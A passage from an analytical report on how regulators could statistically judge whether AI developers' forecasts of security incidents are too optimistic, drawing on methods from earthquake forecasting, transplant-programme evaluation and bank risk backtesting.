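| All of Irregular's tests in one group, others separate | 7.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

The wait varies more than sevenfold depending on a judgement about one contractor. If the outsider treats the year as three faults and counts only faults, the wait is 2.9 years. That is about half the wait in the last row, because one unusually large group can no longer have a large effect on the count.

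If the causes are unknown, the outsider can divide the record into equal periods and compare the variance of the counts with their mean. This takes a lot of data. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (Werner, Zechar and colleagues, 2010) makes this comparison for twenty five-year periods of Italian earthquakes. The counts had a mean of 8.55 and a variance of 23.73, a ratio of 2.8. About one period in twenty should have fallen outside the 95% range of a Poisson distribution, but four of the twenty did. The researchers warn that Poisson forecasts will therefore fail tests more often than they should.

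They then fitted a negative binomial distribution, which has a second parameter that lets the variance exceed the mean. Even with a century of data and 171 earthquakes, their 95% range for that fit implies a clustering factor from 1.4 to 5.9. If the clustering of precursor events were equally uncertain, the 1.7-year wait for five developers could be from two and a half to ten years.

Estimates of clustering also tend to be too low, particularly in small samples. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter* (Lloyd-Smith, 2007) found this by simulating how many people each infected person infects, with samples of 10 to 300 people. The confidence intervals were usually too narrow, and missing half of the infections made the estimates more biased and less precise. An outsider with a few years of incomplete incident reports is therefore likely to underestimate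 clustering, and so to overestimate the strength of the evidence against developers.

Counting more minor incidents may help less than expected. *Earthquake Number Forecasts Testing* (2016) finds that the Poisson distribution fits earthquake counts badly in most cases, especially when the records include smaller earthquakes. If minor incidents at AI developers also cluster more than serious ones, the extra incidents from a lower reporting threshold would add less evidence than the same number of independent incidents.

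A regulator could instead ask developers to forecast the clustering. *Forecasting the full distribution of earthquake numbers is fair, robust and better* (2019) favours forecasts that give a probability for every possible count instead of only the expected number. A developer would state its chance of no breaches, one breach, two breaches and so on. This is fairer to a developer whose incidents come in groups, but it also makes an optimistic developer somewhat harder to catch. The California study replaced its Poisson forecast with a negative binomial one that had the same expected numbers, and the new forecast passed for every past period.

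In the running example, a developer with R = 1 and k = 3 could claim a clustering factor of three, which would raise the threshold for a flag from four events to five. If its incidents were actually independent, the test's power would fall from 35% to 18%, even though the developer had not changed its expected number of events. A regulator would do better to set one clustering factor for all developers in advance, based on their combined record.

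## What can a Bayesian track-record estimate say after a few years?

When a developer's forecasts imply one event in three years and three events happen, the count test does not flag the developer. A Bayesian estimate can still show how far the record should move an outsider's opinion. Under one reasonable choice of prior, or starting assumption, the chance that the developer's true rate is more than double its reported rate rises from 9% to 29%. With other defensible priors, the same record gives anything from 2% to 63%.

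### The gamma–Poisson model

The prior is a probability distribution for the optimism factor k before any events have happened. The simplest choice is a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers with two settings, a and b. Its mean is a/b and its variance is a/b². The height of the curve at each value of k is proportional to

k^(a−1) · e^(−bk)

If k is the true factor, the expected number of events is kR, so the Poisson probability of x events is proportional to

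k^x · e^(−kR)

Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

k^(a+x−1) · e^(−(b+R)k)

A prior of Gamma(a, b) becomes a posterior of Gamma(a + x, b + R), and the new estimate of k is (a + x)/(b + R). The prior has the same effect as an earlier record in which the developer forecast b events and a events happened.

With a prior of Gamma(2, 2), the outsider expects the developer to be accurate on average but allows for large errors in either direction. The table shows the results for the running example, where R = 1 after three years.

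| Events in three years | Estimate of k | Chance that k exceeds 1 | Chance that k exceeds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only | 1.00 | 41% | 9% |
| 0 | 0.67 | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 42% | 6% |
| 2 | 1.33 | 65% | 15% |
| 3 | 1.67 | 82% | 29% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 92% | 45% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 97% | 61% |

The probabilities are calculated using the fact that, when a is a whole number, the chance that k exceeds c under Gamma(a, b) equals the chance that a Poisson count with mean bc is less than a. After three events the distribution is Gamma(5, 3), so the chance that k exceeds 2 equals the chance that a Poisson count with mean 6 is four or less, which is 29%.

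The estimate of k is 1.67, below the raw ratio of 3 (three events against a forecast of one), because the prior counts as two forecast events and the record as one, which gives the prior two thirds of the weight. At this developer's rate of one forecast event every three years, the Gamma(2, 2) prior carries as much weight as six years of data. Even after nine years and nine events, the estimate is 2.2, and the chance that k exceeds 2 is 58%.

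The prior also keeps the estimate above zero when no events have occurred. The plain ratio would then be zero, which would absurdly mean that the developer faces no risk. The Bayesian estimate is 0.67, with a 20% chance that the developer is at least slightly optimistic.

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which evaluates US transplant programmes every six months, uses the same model with the same prior. Grace Lyden of the Hennepin Healthcare Research Institute describes it in a talk on the registry's methods. The registry compares a programme's graft failures or deaths with the number expected from a national model of patients' risks, so a programme cannot lower the expected number by being optimistic.

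### How much depends on the prior?

The effect of the prior is easiest to see with only two possibilities, k = 1 and k = 3. Three events in three years are 3.7 times as probable under k = 3 as under k = 1, and this likelihood ratio multiplies whatever odds the outsider initially gave k = 3 over k = 1.

| Prior chance that k = 3 | After three years and three events | After nine years and nine events |
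|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 72% |
| 20% | 48% | 92% |
| 50% | 79% | 98% |

Someone who began with even odds that the developer was optimistic now thinks it probably is, while someone who began at 20% is undecided, even though both have read the same record correctly. After nine years, their estimates are close enough that the difference hardly matters.

The 79% is much higher than the 29% in the earlier table partly because the two-way comparison allows k to be only 1 or 3, so any evidence against accuracy is evidence for threefold optimism. The gamma prior also allows values in between, such as k = 1.5, which explains three events fairly well.

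Gamma priors can differ in their average and in their strength, meaning how many years of data they count as. The next table compares four such priors by the chance that k exceeds 2.

| Prior | Average k | Worth in years of data | Before any data | Three years, three events | Nine years, nine events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamma(2, 2) | 1 | 6 | 9% | 29% | 58% |
| Gamma(0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1.5 | 16% | 54% | 78% |
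| Gamma(2, 1) | 2 | 3 | 41% | 63% | 82% |
| Gamma(10, 10) | 1 | 30 | 0.5% | 2% | 6% |

The last prior would suit a developer very well. Nine years of events at three times the forecast rate barely change it, yet it looks as neutral as the first two because it also assumes accuracy on average. A regulator negotiating over priors should therefore check their strength at least as closely as their average.

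For the same reason, developers should not choose their own priors. The regulator could set one prior for all of them, publish it before the first forecast resolves, and state its strength in years. SRTR, the transplant registry, chose its prior centrally. It tried several and, with help from its technical advisory committee, settled on Gamma(2, 2) because it was relatively weak. A regulator of AI developers has less evidence for choosing a prior, since no developer has a record of scored risk forecasts.

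Publishing results under several priors would be more honest than defending one. For the running example, a report might give 29% under the official prior and 29% to 63% across the first three priors in the table. It could also include the likelihood ratio so that readers with other priors can calculate their own estimates.

### A precedent from banking

Banks have to estimate the probability of default even for loans that almost never default, such as those to governments and other banks. Many estimate it with an upper confidence bound, the highest default rate that the record does not rule out at a chosen confidence level. Tasche (2011) aimed to end the arguments between banks and supervisors over which level to use in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*.

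Suppose one of 1,000 borrowers defaults in a year. The observed rate is 0.1%, but the upper bound is 0.17% at 50% confidence, 0.27% at 75% and 0.47% at 95%. The bank must pick one. The Bayesian alternative starts with a flat prior, which treats every default probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and takes the average of the resulting distribution:

(1 + 1)/(1,000 + 2) = 0.20%

Tasche also proves that, if defaults are independent, the confidence bounds are percentiles of a Bayesian posterior distribution, so a method that seems to avoid priors gives the same answers as using one particular prior. That prior is slightly more pessimistic than the flat one, and its average estimate is also 0.20%.

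A regulator could not simply copy the flat prior. It adds about one event to the record, which doubles the bank's estimate. In the running example, it would raise the estimate of k after three events from 3 to 4 and put the chance that k exceeds 2 at 86%. A flat prior on k is not neutral about optimism, because it gives k the same chance of lying between 9 and 10 as between 0 and 1.

After three years without an event, the 95% point for k is 3 under the flat prior, the same limit a cautious regulator would reach without a prior. Under the Gamma(2, 2) prior it is 1.6, so the regulator would multiply the developer's forecasts by 1.6 instead of 3.

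For banks, clustering affects the estimate far more than the choice between these two priors. Defaults tend to come together in bad years, so a single quiet year may only mean that conditions were good for everyone. When Tasche assumes a correlation of 0.18, a typical value in banking rules, the estimate rises from 0.20% to 1.70%. With 0.24, the top of the official range, it is 2.72%. Changing the prior at a correlation of 0.18 raises the estimate only from 1.70% to 1.75%. He sees no convincing reason to prefer either correlation.

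Real defaults are uneven enough to justify the concern. Tasche uses Moody's figures, which show 54 defaults from 1990 to 2010 among companies and other borrowers with good credit ratings. Thirty-nine happened in three years, and eleven years had none. Several quiet years at an AI developer could be equally misleading if its incidents also depend on some shared condition.

### Borrowing information from other developers

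A hierarchical model is a compromise between complete pooling, which gives all developers the same k, and separate tests, which treat them as unrelated. It assumes that each developer has its own k, drawn from a common distribution whose average and spread the data help determine. It can treat types of event the same way.

Jones and Spiegelhalter, in *The Identification of “Unusual” Health-Care Providers From a Hierarchical Model*, give the basic formula for hospitals:

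estimate = w × own result + (1 − w) × group average

The weight w is the variance between hospitals divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to luck. When hospitals differ a lot or have long records, w is close to 1 and each hospital's estimate stays close to its own result. When a hospital has little data, its estimate moves most of the way to the average, which statisticians call shrinkage. In the gamma–Poisson model, w = R/(b + R).

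Suppose four of five developers are accurate and the fifth has k = 3. After nine years each has R = 3, and by chance each has had the number of events its true risk implies: 3, 3, 3, 3 and 9. The average count is 4.2 and the variance is 7.2. Luck alone would produce a variance of about 4.2, so the remaining 3.0 is the estimate of real differences between developers. Fitting a gamma distribution gives b = 4.2 and w = 0.42. The model then estimates k at 2.1 for the optimist and 1.2 for the others. These estimates are in the right order, but they make the optimist look better than it is and the accurate developers look worse.

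After three years the counts would be 1, 1, 1, 1 and 3. Their variance is 0.8, which is less than the 1.4 expected from luck, so the estimated spread between developers is zero. All five developers, including the optimist, now get the same estimate, k = 1.4.

Five developers are too few to estimate the spread well, even with much longer records. If a regulator knew all five values of k exactly, and they followed a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation would still run from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Jones and Spiegelhalter's examples have 37 hospitals, 163 hospital trusts and 352 local authorities. For small groups, they advise either adjusting the estimates for this uncertainty or using a fully Bayesian model, which also puts a prior on the spread.

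That second prior is also open to dispute. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows that the popular inverse-gamma family can cause serious problems even when analysts mean it to be uninformative. For small numbers of groups, Gelman suggests the half-t family, the positive half of a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails. Simulations in *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) mostly support this suggestion. Half-t priors gave less bias, although the inverse-gamma intervals were usually narrower and about as reliable. With five developers, either prior would strongly influence how far the model moves each developer's estimate towards the average.

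Shrinkage can make the worst performers harder to identify. *Nonhierarchical vs hierarchical modeling to measure hospital performance* (Mathias, 2016) summarises a study of hospitals that treated few patients. Hierarchical models, which use shrinkage, missed 90.6% of the low-quality hospitals, while models without it missed 65.3%. But only 5.3% of the hospitals that the hierarchical models classified as low-quality were average, compared with 38.9% for the models without shrinkage. That trade would suit a regulator that mainly fears false accusations, but might not suit one that mainly fears missing a dangerous developer.

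*Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization* (2015) makes a more basic criticism of the US government's hospital ratings. The model behind the ratings predicts that a small hospital's death rate is about average because there is little data to show otherwise. The paper asks whether this is "a discovery or an assumption" and points out that death rates are typically higher at hospitals with few patients.

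Hospitals had raised similar complaints, and the government asked for an independent review. That review, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), defended shrinkage because the raw rates of small hospitals vary too much by luck. It also gave high priority to studying whether hospitals' rates should be shrunk towards the average of similar hospitals instead of the national average. *Improving the Accuracy of Hospital Report Cards* (Glance, Thirukumaran and colleagues, 2020) took up this idea, using the link between a hospital's number of patients and their outcomes. AI developers might similarly be grouped by their security practices, but five companies are too few to show which practices matter.

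Two of Jones and Spiegelhalter's other recommendations are easier to adopt. They suggest pulling extreme results closer to the rest before estimating the spread, so that a very bad hospital does not make other bad results look normal. They also object to flagging a hospital because its rate is probably above average, since about half of all hospitals have above-average rates. An external standard is better. *Improving the statistical approach to health care provider profiling* uses the probability that a hospital's true death rate for heart surgery exceeded 3.33% as an example.

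Developers' forecasts provide a standard that doesn't depend on the rest of the industry, because k = 1 always means accurate forecasts. If all five developers had k = 3, none would stand out from the group, but all would be well above 1.

Separate estimates for each type of event can also reveal errors that complete pooling hides. Suppose a developer forecasts four common events and 0.5 rare ones, and three common and two rare events happen. With a Gamma(2, 2) prior, pooling the types gives k = 1.1, which suggests the forecasts are close to accurate. Separate estimates are 0.8 for the common type and 1.6 for the rare one, with a 27% chance that the developer understates the rare risk by more than half. A hierarchical model would pull these two estimates closer together, by an amount that depends on how similar the errors for different types have been.

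### Could a model of forecasting skill do better?

Item-response models, which come from educational testing, estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) adapted them to a tournament of geopolitical forecasts. The adapted model also estimates how well each question separates skilled forecasters from unskilled ones, and gives more weight to the questions that do this best.

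The model was fitted to 241 very active forecasters and 157 yes/no questions, and each person answered at least 127 questions. Skill estimates from the first three years explained 39% of the variation in 130 forecasters' Brier scores in the fourth year. Their earlier Brier scores alone explained 37%, so the improvement was small for a model that needs so much data.

Having few forecasters per question is a bigger obstacle than missing answers. In simulations with 300 forecasters, Bo and colleagues deleted 80% of the forecasts, and the model's skill estimates still had a correlation of at least 0.85 with true skill. Each forecaster then had about 31 answers, but each question still had about 60 forecasters. If only one developer forecasts an incident, the model cannot separate the difficulty of the question from the skill of the forecaster.

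The model is also badly suited to rare harms. It rounds forecasts to the nearest 20%, so the running example's forecasts of one in twelve would become zero. It fitted poorly for 13 of the 32 questions where the status quo changed, compared with 7 of the 120 where it did not, and a precursor event is such a change. For developers, the gamma–Poisson model is cruder but more useful, because it measures optimism directly and can use a record of one event.

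### From an estimate to an audit

A probability of 29% does not determine what a regulator should do. That depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the chance that k exceeds 2, and suppose that failing to audit such a developer costs four times as much as auditing one needlessly. An audit is worthwhile if

4p > 1 − p

which means p > 20%. Three events in three years give 29%, so the regulator should audit. Two events give 15%, so it should not.

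The Bayesian rule calls for an audit after three events, while the count test requires four. The lower threshold raises the chance of catching a developer with k = 3 from 35% to 58%, but it also raises the chance of auditing an accurate developer from 1.9% to 8%. If all five developers were accurate, there would be a 34% chance of at least one needless audit in three years. Both methods use the same information from the count, so the extra power comes from accepting more false alarms. The advantage of the Bayesian rule is that the regulator has to state the costs that justify the threshold, whereas the 5% in the count test is only a convention.

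The regulator can also work out how high a prior chance of k = 3 someone needs to support an audit. With the same costs, and only k = 1 and k = 3 possible, three events justify an audit for anyone whose prior was at least 6%. With no events, the prior must be at least 65%. People who disagree about a developer can often agree that their priors are above 6%, which may be enough to decide on an audit after three events.

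The US transplant network used a similar rule in 2016. It flagged a programme if there was a 75% chance that its rate of bad outcomes was more than 1.2 times the expected rate, or a 10% chance that it was more than 2.5 times. In the running example, three events give probabilities of 71% and 13%, so the second condition would flag the developer, but two events would not be enough. *An evaluation of the organ procurement and transplantation network's expanded post-transplant performance* (Malamon, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports that the network approved new outcome measures in July 2022.

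According to SRTR's *A Bayesian method for identifying transplant programs for further peer review*, the registry checked such rules by simulating programmes that performed as expected and programmes with twice the expected rate. A regulator could run the same simulations for k = 1 and k = 2. SRTR found that its earlier rule, which used a 5% test for larger programmes and flagged very small ones after a single bad outcome, flagged many small programmes by mistake.

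A stricter standard can require more evidence than the count test. *Centers performance for end-stage kidney replacement therapy* gives the example of labelling a provider an outlier only if there is a 95% chance that it exceeds the benchmark. With a benchmark of k = 1, the developer in the running example would need five events in three years to be labelled an outlier.

Developers could reasonably object to being penalised on the basis of a prior. A company with three incidents might argue that the case against it rests partly on what the regulator believed before any of them happened, and that another expert's prior would have cleared it, as Gamma(10, 10) does.

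The prior usually protects the developer. Without one, three events against a forecast of one give an estimate of k = 3, which a Gamma(2, 2) prior reduces to 1.67. The count test also requires judgements about the false alarm rate and which events to combine, and Tasche showed that confidence bounds can be equivalent to using a prior. If the regulator publishes one prior for everyone in advance, no developer can claim that the regulator chose it to reach a particular verdict.

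These replies are persuasive for audits, where a mistake wastes some time and money, but weaker for fines or a ban on deployment. If wrongly penalising a developer is four times as bad as failing to penalise one with k above 2, the required probability that k exceeds 2 rises from 20% to 80%. With the Gamma(2, 2) prior, reaching 80% takes at least twelve events in nine years, and a developer with k = 3 has only a 20% chance of having that many. A regulator could also require the evidence to pass the threshold under every prior in a published range, which would answer the objection but make penalties even rarer. For the first decade, then, a Bayesian record could justify audits much more often than penalties.

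## Can an optimistic reporter be told from an honest one who misjudged?

Scores can separate lasting optimism from honest misjudgement, but only over several rounds of forecasting, no matter how many events each round contains. If an honest developer's estimates are typically wrong by a factor of two, it takes at least three rounds to detect a developer with k = 3 and seven to detect one with k = 2. Scores alone can't show whether the optimism is deliberate.

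Suppose a developer forecasts one breach in three years and three happen. Apart from luck, there are three possible explanations. The staff may have expected three breaches but forecast one to win approval. They may have sincerely expected one because they habitually overestimate their safeguards. Or their methods may be sound on average but have missed something this time. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) distinguishes the first two, calling deliberate optimism deception and sincere optimism delusion.

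How a regulator should respond to a forecast that was too low depends on why it was too low. If the developer is habitually optimistic, sincerely or not, the regulator can multiply its next forecast by k. The same correction would make the next forecast too high if the developer had made a single honest error. A penalty for lying would be justified only if the developer deliberately understated the risk.

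### Why more events are not enough

A forecasting round is one occasion on which a developer assesses its risks, together with all the forecasts based on that assessment. If the developer underestimates how well its new model can hack, every breach forecast in the round will be too low. In a simple model of this,

true rate = reported rate × k × e^ε

The optimism factor k is the same in every round, while the honest error ε varies between rounds and follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An honest developer has k = 1, so its reports are too low as often as they are too high.

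If σ = ln 2, or 0.69, the true rate is between half and twice the reported rate in about two thirds of rounds. It is more than double the reported rate in about one round in six and more than triple in one in eighteen.

Suppose a round contains so many events that the outsider learns the true rate exactly, and it is three times the reported rate. The developer may have k = 3, or it may be honest and have misjudged the risk this round. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the outsider can flag only ratios above e^(1.645σ), which is 3.1. A developer with k = 3 exceeds that in 48% of rounds, so one round is not enough to tell the two apart reliably, even with unlimited events.

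Averaging over n rounds reduces the standard deviation of the error to σ/√n. For 80% power, the average logarithm of the ratio must be expected to lie 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.49 of these standard deviations above zero. Setting ln k equal to 2.49σ/√n gives

n = (2.49σ / ln k)²

The table rounds n up to whole rounds.

| Optimism factor k | Typical honest error of 1.5 times | Typical honest error of 2 times | Typical honest error of 3 times |
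|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 | 19 | 46 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

These figures are minimums because real rounds also involve luck. More events per round reduce the effect of luck but not the honest error. With a typical error of a factor of two, an outsider needs about four rounds to detect k = 3 if each has ten actual events, and three if each has a hundred or even a million. The earlier estimate of the wait for k = 3 was 2.2 years at four events a year, but if the developer reassesses its risks only once a year, the wait is at least three years.

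The floor also assumes that the outsider knows σ. If the outsider has to estimate σ from the same few rounds, the numbers rise to about five for k = 3 and eight for k = 2.

An outsider who ignores honest error will accuse too many honest developers, and a longer record can make this worse. In the running example, the count test wrongly flags an accurate developer 1.9% of the time after three years. For an honest developer whose forecasts carry one typical error throughout the period, the rate is about 8%. After nine years, the rate is 3.4% for the accurate developer and about 17% for the one with the same error throughout. With unlimited events, the second rate would approach 50%, because the test would detect any true rate even slightly above the forecast.

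The developer can correct part of this problem. Doubling a rate adds more events than halving it removes, so a developer whose forecasts are too low as often as too high will, in the long run, see about 27% more events than it forecasts. Raising its forecasts to allow for this would reduce the 17% to about 10%.

A regulator might try to get more rounds by asking for forecasts every quarter, but this helps only if the errors are independent from quarter to quarter. A developer that reuses its assumptions repeats the same mistake, so four such forecasts count as one round.

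Banking records suggest that shared errors can last for years. Large banks estimate each day how much they could lose on their trading, and the loss should exceed the estimate on one trading day in a hundred, or about 0.63 times a quarter. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, found an average of 0.54 in a sample of 16 banks, which is close to the expected rate, but the average was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. Because the rate stayed far below or above the expected one for years at a time, from a seventh of it to 2.4 times as high, twelve years of daily forecasts were more like three independent tests than thousands.

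### How approval can make honest forecasts look optimistic

The model treats any error that persists from round to round as bias. Bent Flyvbjerg similarly argues that honest mistakes in forecasting the costs of large infrastructure projects should scatter more evenly around zero. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, reply that honest forecasts can produce one-sided errors when people use them to choose which projects go ahead.

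The same thing could happen with AI models. Suppose every model has a true risk of 10%, and an honest developer is equally likely to estimate 5% or 15%, so its estimates are right on average. If the regulator approves only models with a reported risk below 10%, every approved model has a forecast of 5%. Harmful events then happen twice as often as forecast, so the record shows k = 2, and more rounds only make that result more certain.

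Eliasson and Fosgerau prove that a stricter cut-off makes this bias larger. They see substantial evidence of deliberate deception, but say that one-sided errors alone don't prove it. A regulator could avoid the problem by relying on forecasts that resolve whether or not it approves the model, such as the chance that someone steals the weights of a model still in testing.

A company can create the same bias internally by selecting among honest estimates. If five teams each make an honest estimate that is typically off by a factor of two, and managers submit the lowest, the submitted forecast will typically be too low by a factor of about 2.2.

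### How far back should the record go?

Old rounds help only if they reveal something about the people and methods behind today's forecasts, which is doubtful when the technology changes within months. METR, which examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026, estimated that the company was improving its models' capabilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If the doubled pace continued, a nine-year record would cover as much progress as eighteen years at the old pace.

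The estimate may be too high for practical work. METR acknowledged that its measure favours tasks that are easy to check, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show models doing far worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. But even at the old pace, nine years would cover many generations of models.

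A rising incident rate can also make an honest developer look optimistic. The breaches disclosed in 2026 suggest that incidents have become more frequent, although closer searching may explain part of the rise. Suppose the true rate doubles every year. A developer that forecasts next year's rate by averaging the last three years will be too low by a factor of 3.4, and one that uses only last year's rate will be too low by a factor of two. Both are sincere, but they will repeat these errors every year until they allow for the trend.

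An outsider must also choose how much history to use. Suppose a developer was accurate for three years, then changed its methods and has had k = 3 for the three years since. The last three years give an estimate of k that is right on average but noisy. All six years give a steadier estimate, but it is centred on 2 instead of 3. The table compares the typical (root mean square) errors of the two estimates, assuming the developer forecasts the same number of events in each three-year period.

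| Actual events a year since the change | Typical error using the last three years | Typical error using all six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

When there are fewer than two actual events a year, the outsider does better with the full record, even though half of it is out of date. The counting rule determines whether the 2026 average per developer is above or below two, and therefore which window is better.

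*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) describes a way to use the data to choose how much history to keep. In one example, an average changes halfway through 500 observations. The method compares the estimate from the latest 250 with the estimate from all 500, and drops the older data if the gap is too large to be noise. With one actual event a year since the change, the developer above would average one event in the first three years and three in the next three years. The expected difference is two events, with a standard deviation of two, so the outsider usually could not tell that anything had changed.

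Economists can use longer windows because they have more data and what they measure changes more slowly. In tests on monthly inflation, *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) found that windows of 120 to 240 months worked best, and that 60 months was clearly too short. Ten to twenty years would be far too long for AI developers. Bank supervisors use only the last twelve months, but that gives them about 250 daily results.

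New kinds of incident have short records even if the outsider chooses a long window. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) allow for this by dividing the number of events of each type by the time since that type of risk began. Years in which no model could break into an outside company are not evidence that a developer forecasts break-ins well.

The floor and the pace of change together make mild optimism very hard to measure. An outsider needs seven yearly rounds to detect k = 2, and by then the developer may have replaced the staff and methods that produced the first few rounds.

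### Do other developers' errors help?

If every developer's forecasts were too low in the same year, an industry-wide surprise could plausibly explain it. If only one developer's were, bias or poor judgement at that developer is more likely. Comparing developers can therefore help remove the part of the honest error that comes from shared surprises.

Suppose five developers are typically off by a factor of two, and three quarters of the variance in their errors comes from surprises they all share. If an outsider with plenty of events compares one developer's error with the average of the other four, the shared part cancels, and the number of rounds needed falls from three to one for k = 3 and from seven to two for k = 2. If none of the error is shared, the comparison only adds the other developers' noise, and the number of rounds rises to four for k = 3 and eight for k = 2.

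This method detects only developers that are more optimistic than the rest. If all five have k = 3, their optimism cancels too. That could easily happen, because they all want approval to deploy their models.

Begley and colleagues refined this comparison. They compared banks within the same quarter to remove market-wide shocks, and compared each bank with its own average to remove lasting differences in skill. They checked whether banks underestimated their losses more often after their capital fell, when a low risk estimate would save them the most. A fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital ratio led to 1.17 more underestimates in the next quarter, more than twice the average of 0.54.

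Banks with the most to gain from a low risk estimate underestimated their risk more often, especially when the whole financial system was under stress. Many banks' estimates failed in 2007–2009, so a supervisor could have blamed the crisis for all of the failures. A shock that surprises everyone can therefore hide deliberate understatement.

Applied to AI developers, the method would compare each one with its own average, so it could detect optimism that varied with the incentive but not constant optimism. It also needs a lot of data. The main sample had 497 quarterly observations, which five developers would take about 25 years to produce.

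A company's forecasts can also be compared with those of outside forecasters, who don't need approval to deploy anything. For example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called the size of the AI-driven speed-up that METR found at Anthropic "very unexpected". In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times. If Anthropic had publicly forecast 1.3 times, its error would have been weak evidence of bias, because outside forecasters also expected too little.

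But thezvi was not surprised, and says people inside the companies had been warning of rapid progress. So outsiders' surprise doesn't excuse a developer that had better information. A regulator would need to ask what the developer knew when it made the forecast, as well as what everyone else expected.

Bank supervisors already make some allowance for surprises that affect many banks at once. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) says that a burst of volatility that nearly all models failed to predict doesn't necessarily mean a bank should redesign its model. According to the consultancy Zanders, regulators temporarily exempted some of the failures that Covid-19 caused. For banks with the worst records, the Basel Committee wanted such leniency only in the most extraordinary circumstances. That limit is sensible for AI forecasts too, because every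 developer with a bad year will want to blame an industry-wide surprise.

### What would show intent?

The most direct evidence of deliberate understatement is an internal forecast higher than the submitted one. If a developer's security team puts the chance of a breach at one in four and the company submits one in twelve, the regulator has a reason to investigate before a breach happens.

Two forecasts are comparable only if they cover the same event and period and use the same information. Anthropic published a speed-up of 1.7 times for its Haiku 5.5 model, while METR's comparable estimate was 1.9. Infobae reports an innocent explanation for the difference, which is that METR's data included newer, unreleased models.

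Casual internal opinions are also poor evidence. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal messaging system, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these answers very little weight because employees put little effort into them, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A regulator that treated such a poll as the company's true belief would wrongly conclude that the official figure was a lie.

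The full set of internal forecasts is more useful than one high number because drafts could show whether managers repeatedly chose the lowest estimate, or changed the method only when it produced an inconvenient result. An honest error is also less likely if a developer's forecasts drop just before it seeks approval and its safeguards have not improved. Begley and colleagues found a similar pattern in banks, whose reported risk responded less to past market volatility when their capital was low.

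A regulator could also interview the forecasters. *Forecasting inaccuracies* describes a survey and interviews with people involved in traffic forecasting. The answers supported technical problems and manipulation as causes of one-sided errors more strongly than sincere optimism. But people may not admit to manipulation or recognise their own optimism, so interviews work best alongside documents.

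Bank supervisors avoid having to prove intent in doubtful cases. The Basel Committee recommends that banks document every failure and explain its cause, such as a faulty calculation, an imprecise model, bad luck or an unexpected change in the market. When the number of failures is suspicious but not conclusive, the bank has to show that its model is sound. An AI regulator could likewise require a developer with a poor record to explain its misses or accept an upward correction, and reserve accusations of dishonesty for cases with internal evidence.

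That requires access to internal records. METR's work at Anthropic suggests that developers may grant it. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary, lists forecasts of future models' metrics among the data METR saw. But these were not forecasts of harm, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. A regulator with similar access could compare a developer's internal forecasts with those it submitted, but if the developer could redact the results, the public would have to trust the regulator's findings.

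## What have other fields learned from scoring rare events?

One bank produces as many scorable events in a year as the developer in the running example forecasts in seven and a half years. Even so, bank supervisors raise a bank's capital requirement in steps as its forecasts fail, without waiting for proof that it understates its risk. Surgery, nuclear power and self-driving cars have had the same problem of too few events, and only self-driving cars have largely overcome it, by driving far more miles.

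### Banks pay more before anyone has proof

A large bank's trading loss should exceed its stated daily figure on one day in a hundred. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate bank would average 2.5 exceedances (R = 2.5), while a bank whose losses exceed the figure twice as often as they should (k = 2) would average five.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, divided the possible results into three zones. Required capital depends on the bank's average stated loss times a multiplier, which rises with the number of exceedances.

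| Exceedances in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance if accurate | Chance if k = 2 | Chance if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

An accurate bank leaves the green zone about one year in nine, while a bank with twice the stated exceedance rate stays in it 44% of the time. Moving the boundary makes one error rarer and the other more common. If the yellow zone began at seven exceedances, an accurate bank would reach it 1.4% of the time, but a bank with twice the stated rate would stay in the green zone in 76% of years. The Committee therefore rejected a single pass mark. It accepted the scheme despite its low power because it thought the alternatives, pure judgement or no incentive at all, were worse.

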